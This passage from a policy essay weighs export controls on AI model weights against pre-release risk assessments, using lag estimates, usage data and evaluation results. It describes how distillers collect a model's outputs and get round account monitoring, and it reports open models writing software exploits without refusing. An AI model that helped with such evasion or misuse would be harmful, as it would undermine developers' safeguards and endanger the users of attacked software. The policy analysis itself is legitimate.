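The R Street Institute thinks this switching has already begun. It argues that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, which it says lasted 18 days, helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington can turn off American AI. The argument is plausible, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the order, but the essay gives no figure for how many customers switched.

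### The software industry's evidence

Software companies also argue that losing access to open-weight models would be expensive. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents the enterprise software industry, told lawmakers in December 2026 that open models bring benefits across industry sectors, including lower AI costs.

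The alliance's members would gain from cheaper models even if other people suffered the harm from misuse. Victoria Espinel, its chief executive, writes that enterprise software companies build with both open and closed models and often let customers bring their own models. The members' claim about costs is still believable, because it matches what companies that use Chinese models told the committees.

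The alliance's case for access is compatible with release assessments. Espinel (2026) asks governments to invest in shared evaluation frameworks and adversarial testing tools. This investment would make assessments cheaper for developers, but taxpayers would fund it.

Open models can also save money for companies that never use them, because providers of closed models know that their customers could leave. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that open weights increase competition and protect customers from being locked into one provider. Nvidia and Meta also backed the letter (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Microsoft rents out the computers that companies run open models on. Nvidia sells the chips and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, owns Hugging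 Face. If the law made platforms check every recipient, Nvidia would pay for many of the checks.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

The value of lost use also depends on how many people use the models, and that number is hard to measure. Uren reports that the committees drew on data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the token requests it received from the United States went to open models, most of them Chinese.

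This figure leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is not a market share. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more willing than most companies to try a cheap one. The figure also measures volume instead of spending. If every open model cost a thirtieth as much per token as every closed model, open models could receive 60% of the tokens and less than 5% of the money.

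The committees warn that data on spending on such services could also "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because the data leave out companies that run the weights on their own machines.

Jin and colleagues, using other measures, found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Software developers in both countries adopted the main open models at similar rates immediately after release, though growth levelled off sooner in the United States.

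US patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal and political concerns discourage companies from disclosing their use of Chinese models. Timing may also contribute, since the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing and DeepSeek became widely known only in January 2025.

The same study raises the possibility that US export controls encourage Chinese open models. Around major US policy events, weekly copying of Chinese-linked language-model projects on the software platform GitHub rose by 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American-linked projects. The difference was greatest around controls on advanced computing. This does not prove that the controls caused the increase, because Chinese developers may have been responding to new models released at about the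 same time. The controls also restricted chips, and a control on model weights might have a different effect. If the controls did cause the increase, they helped the Chinese open models that American developers compete with.

### The cost of switching later

The House Homeland Security Committee fears that cheap models will become expensive once companies depend on them. It cites network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Many small American carriers bought this equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

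That figure is a poor guide to the cost of replacing AI models, because changing software doesn't require work on towers. But a company first has to find the models, which other firms may have modified, renamed and built into their products. The committees say that replacing them can take months of work. Anysphere, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

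The committees' recommendations would also cost money. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" (an inventory of the AI components in a product) and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Contractors would have to trace the models their suppliers use, and small contractors would again have the least money to do it.

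The committees also want a national programme to develop American open models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing facilities, and buy the models to create demand. Taxpayers would pay for the programme, but it could reduce two of the other costs. Small developers could use the testing facilities for their release assessments, and companies that gave up Chinese models would have a better alternative.

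## Which risks each policy reduces

Whether a policy reduces a risk depends on who would cause the harm and what else that person could use. The table compares a narrow version of each policy in five cases. The export control lets only people who pass an identity check obtain a powerful model's weights, and the release assessment requires the developer to withhold or restrict a dangerous model.

| Case | Export control | Release assessment |
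|---|---|---|
| A rival state's laboratory wants to build on a US model | Delays the laboratory, unless it finds an intermediary or already has an equally good model | Little effect if the model passes the misuse tests |
| A foreign criminal group wants a US model | Stops groups in restricted countries that cannot find an intermediary | Stops groups everywhere if the developer withholds the model |
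| A domestic offender wants a US model | Almost no effect | Stops the offender if the developer withholds the model |
| Somebody uses a foreign open model instead | No effect, and may encourage the switch | No effect unless the foreign developer also has to comply |
| Somebody steals the weights | Adds penalties for sending them abroad | Can show which weights need the most protection |

The policies differ most in how they reduce the risk of ordinary crime. Export controls rely on a list of restricted countries, which is a poor guide to where criminals live. A ransomware group in a restricted country needs only one accomplice elsewhere who can pass the identity check, and a group in a friendly country needs none. An American citizen planning an attack at home would also pass. An assessment doesn't require anyone to identify criminals, because the developer doesn't publish the weights if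 the model would give them serious help.

Both policies reduce risk less once criminals can download another model that is equally useful. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 test of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Withholding an American model that could do the same would now do little to prevent this kind of attack.

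Neither policy directly binds foreign developers, although the United States could put conditions on access to its market. Export controls are more likely than risk assessments to push people towards foreign models, because every recipient of a controlled model has to pass a check.

Wilson and Hine, writing in Just Security, criticize export controls because model weights can be stolen. Assessments are just as vulnerable to theft, since a developer that withholds a dangerous model still has to keep it on a server that somebody might break into. A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights is already breaking the law, so an extra export offence is unlikely to deter it, though it might deter a company that wants to use the stolen weights and also do business in the United States. An assessment could help more if an adverse result required the developer to improve its security.

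### Would controls stop Chinese use of American models?

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models, with 13 billion parameters, to build ChatBIT, a military tool for processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions. They had described it in a paper that June. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the army had no permission, but it could not take the weights back.

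The episode shows that a licence term does not stop a military user, but it is weaker evidence that export controls would. Because Meta had made the weights publicly available, an export control could have kept them from the researchers only by stopping Meta from publishing the model. Even then, the researchers might have obtained a copy from someone else or used a Chinese model. Reuters did not establish that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

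Chinese developers depended heavily on American models when NTIA published its 2024 report. The report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* described many American open models as more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and noted that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models that performed about as well. A control on weights might have slowed laboratories that wanted to fine-tune Llama, but not those that copied its design, which Meta had described publicly.

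In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, Dahlgren (2024) asked whether Chinese open models would replace American ones that left the market. Chinese models have since taken much of that market without any enforced US control on weights. The National Law Review reports that the United Arab Emirates built its reasoning model K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Singapore's main national model, SEA-LION, moved to a Qwen base.

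The dependence has not disappeared, since Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers also use American open models extensively. But they found that after the 2022 chip controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as model compression and more efficient fine-tuning. The chip controls may not have caused that shift. If they did, a control on weights might lead Chinese laboratories to put more effort into their own models.

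Export controls could delay Chinese access to new American models and make it more difficult, but the claim that they would stop Chinese use is too strong. These obstacles would matter only while a new model was better than what users could download in China.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a laboratory copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights, by training a new model on a large number of the original's answers. If those answers show how the original works through a problem, the new model can learn some of the method as well as the result.

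The answers can be cheap. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a laboratory would pay $20,000 for a million answers of 2,000 tokens each (2 billion tokens in total). It would still need a reasonably good model to train, but it would save much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

Neither policy prevents distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. An export control on weights doesn't prevent it because the weights never leave the developer's servers. A release assessment may lead a developer to offer a model only through an interface, but a distiller can collect the outputs through that interface.

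A control on foreigners' use of the interface would cover more. While the June 2026 order against Anthropic was in force, foreign laboratories could not openly query its two newest models. But the Harvard Law Review notes that the legal basis for such a control is unsettled. A foreign laboratory could also pay somebody in the United States to collect the models' answers. Developers can look for suspicious accounts, but a distiller can respond by spreading its requests over more accounts.

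Distillation may not copy every ability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Moonshot's model did badly at writing code that exploits software flaws. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse such requests, which leaves a distiller with fewer examples. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones.

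Copying does not explain all Chinese progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for that model's strength, that Z.ai is very good at building models. If so, blocking distillation would slow the company less than American policymakers might hope.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The benefit of a restriction depends partly on how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Several groups' estimates of the lag between closed and open models range from four to eight months.

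Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. It measured capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher.

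CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. It used a method from exam scoring, which gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI converted the results to a scale on which a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

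DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test barely separated them. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they haven't seen, and CAISI had chosen its tests before it knew the results.

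CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for that model, which came out in June 2026. The assessment found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar result for hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

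The two institutes reported scores for Kimi K3 but did not estimate its lag. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on the Chrome test alone.

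| Evaluator | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
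| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cybersecurity | No estimate in months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These figures cover different models and abilities and use different starting points, so they do not show a steady trend. CAISI and AISI measured the lag when a particular model came out, which is when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI's daily average includes that growth and should be longer, but its lenient test lowers the figure.

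Epoch AI acknowledges that it may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, close to CAISI's result for DeepSeek. The analysis also warns that private tests can exaggerate the gap if hosting companies run the open models badly.

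Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones in months also leaves out cost. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, an attacker could make about 71 with the weaker open one.

### How long a restriction can help

The lag is not the same as the time that a restriction gains. A developer may want to publish a model that is already behind the best closed ones, in which case an open equivalent is closer. As a rough guide,

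months gained = usual lag − months since closed models first reached the same capability

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months, withholding one that matches today's best closed models would delay open access to that level of capability by four to eight months. The delay would be one to five months for a model that matches the best closed models of three months ago, and there would probably be no delay for one that matches the best of nine months ago.

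OpenAI's gpt-oss belongs at the bottom of that range for general capability. On Epoch AI's index, the larger version scored 140.8, compared with 145.8 for a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier. The margins of error overlap, but restricting gpt-oss would clearly not have denied anyone an exceptional general model. Meta's Muse Spark is a better candidate for restriction. It scored 155.1 in April 2026, while Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, from the same month, scored 151.6. Those margins overlap too, but publishing Muse Spark's weights then might have given a rival laboratory a better model than any it could already download.

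The formula can miss a dangerous ability that isn't reflected in a general index. In OpenAI's assessment, gpt-oss was clearly better than the Chinese models at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures, although its overall score was ordinary. The time open models take to catch up may also differ after a sudden advance. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will match these two as quickly as they matched earlier models.

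Theft shortens the delay that a restriction imposes on whoever gets the stolen copy. Suppose an open equivalent would appear after six months, and a state has a 10% chance each month of stealing the weights. The restriction would then keep the model from that state for about 4.7 months on average. With a 30% monthly chance, the average falls to 2.9 months.

A delay of a few months can give software companies enough time to repair flaws, but it would hardly affect a rival state developing weapons over ten years. Both policies are therefore more useful for defending against particular attacks than for holding back a country's AI industry.

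### The best case for export controls

An export control applies even if the developer is unwilling to look for problems. If BIS has listed a model, the developer needs a licence whether or not it thinks the model is dangerous. A careless company might run weak tests and persuade itself that publication is safe, but it would still need a licence.

Export controls also address the risk of military use by rival states, which ordinary release assessments leave out. A model might refuse to help with biological weapons and fail at hacking even after modification, but still be very useful to a rival state's military. NTIA lists target recognition, combat simulation and coordinating drone swarms among the military uses a country could develop from an open model.

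An open-weight model also gives rivals the benefit of computing power that chip controls are meant to deny them. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, about 11 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights, Chinese laboratories could have started with the trained model and used their own chips to adapt it.

But in the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Moonshot came close to GPT-5's general capability with far less computing power, so the weights would probably have saved Chinese laboratories less than the ratio of 11 would imply. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that nobody knew how much American open models contributed to rival countries' military research. It also pointed out that state-linked hackers had used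 OpenAI's closed models even though open ones were available.

The case for export controls is strongest for a model that is well ahead of anything a rival country can download and has an identifiable military or industrial use. A developer's risk assessment could cover whether a model meets these conditions by treating a state laboratory as one of the threats. Most developers would need the government's help with this, because intelligence agencies know more about what a foreign military lacks.

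### The best case for assessments

A release assessment covers the risk that an American will use the model to attack other Americans, which export controls do almost nothing to reduce. The developer can also use the assessment to stop a release while it still has the only copy of the model.

The safeguards inside open models offer little protection after publication. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, with its safeguards intact, ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and the model never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent such work in joint British and American tests.

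Risk assessments can find a danger that nobody would infer from the developer's country or the model's size. If two models have the same general ability but only one helps with biological weapons, assessments let the developer make a different decision about each. An export control could distinguish between them only if somebody tested the models first.

An assessment only reduces risk if a bad result can change the release decision. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 included two weeks of testing with vetted partners. The published model still gave attackers the ability to produce the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI later demonstrated. Z.ai may have missed this ability or considered it acceptable because other models could also help attackers.

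### A control triggered by an adverse assessment

The two policies could work together if a failed assessment triggered an export control on that model alone. The developer would test the model and wait for an independent review. If the model passed, the developer could publish its weights without a licence. If it failed, the developer could not publish the weights, and BIS would require a licence before anyone sent them abroad.

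The export control would add most when the developer gives a dangerous model to vetted researchers. Under an assessment alone, a researcher who passes a copy to a foreign laboratory might only have broken a contract. Under the combined policy, the researcher would also have committed an export offence, as might anyone who knowingly helped. Only the recipients of that model would have to follow the rules.

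The June 2026 order shows that BIS can single out individual models quickly. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government relaxed the order for trusted partners on the grounds that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic has since said the government lifted the controls on both models.

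The order came without a published assessment that customers could examine or challenge. The combined policy would require such an assessment before an order. The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that this need not take long. The British and American institutes published preliminary results a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot published the weights. However, they tested only the model's hacking ability and had no power to delay the release.

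An export control could not replace a domestic restriction on release. If it were the only consequence of a failed assessment, the developer could still give the weights to anyone in the United States who passed an identity check, including a domestic offender. The law would have to forbid public release directly and use the export control to limit where the remaining copies go. It would also have to take effect before the weights fell under the exclusion for published material.

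It is harder to decide whether to restrict a model that passes every misuse test but would help a rival state, because an export control would also take a harmless model away from everyone else. The reviewer should require strong evidence that the model is well ahead of what the rival already has. For most models, the measured lags suggest that the months gained on the rival would not justify the loss to other users.

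Linking the policies may also lead developers to test less thoroughly if they expect an adverse finding to bring licence requirements and criminal penalties. The reviewer would therefore need to run the most important tests itself. Thieves could also learn from the finding which weights are worth stealing, so the developer should have to secure the weights before the reviewer publishes it.

The control should end when it no longer keeps a dangerous ability out of anyone's reach. The rule for ending it should compare models on the ability that caused the failure, rather than on training compute, as the abandoned 2025 rule did. For instance, if a model failed because of its hacking skills, BIS would lift the control when an open model with equal hacking skills appeared. The reviewer could check every three months, since the shortest measured lag is about four months. Before the restriction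 on public release was lifted, the reviewer would also need to check that the model had no other dangerous ability that the new open model lacked.
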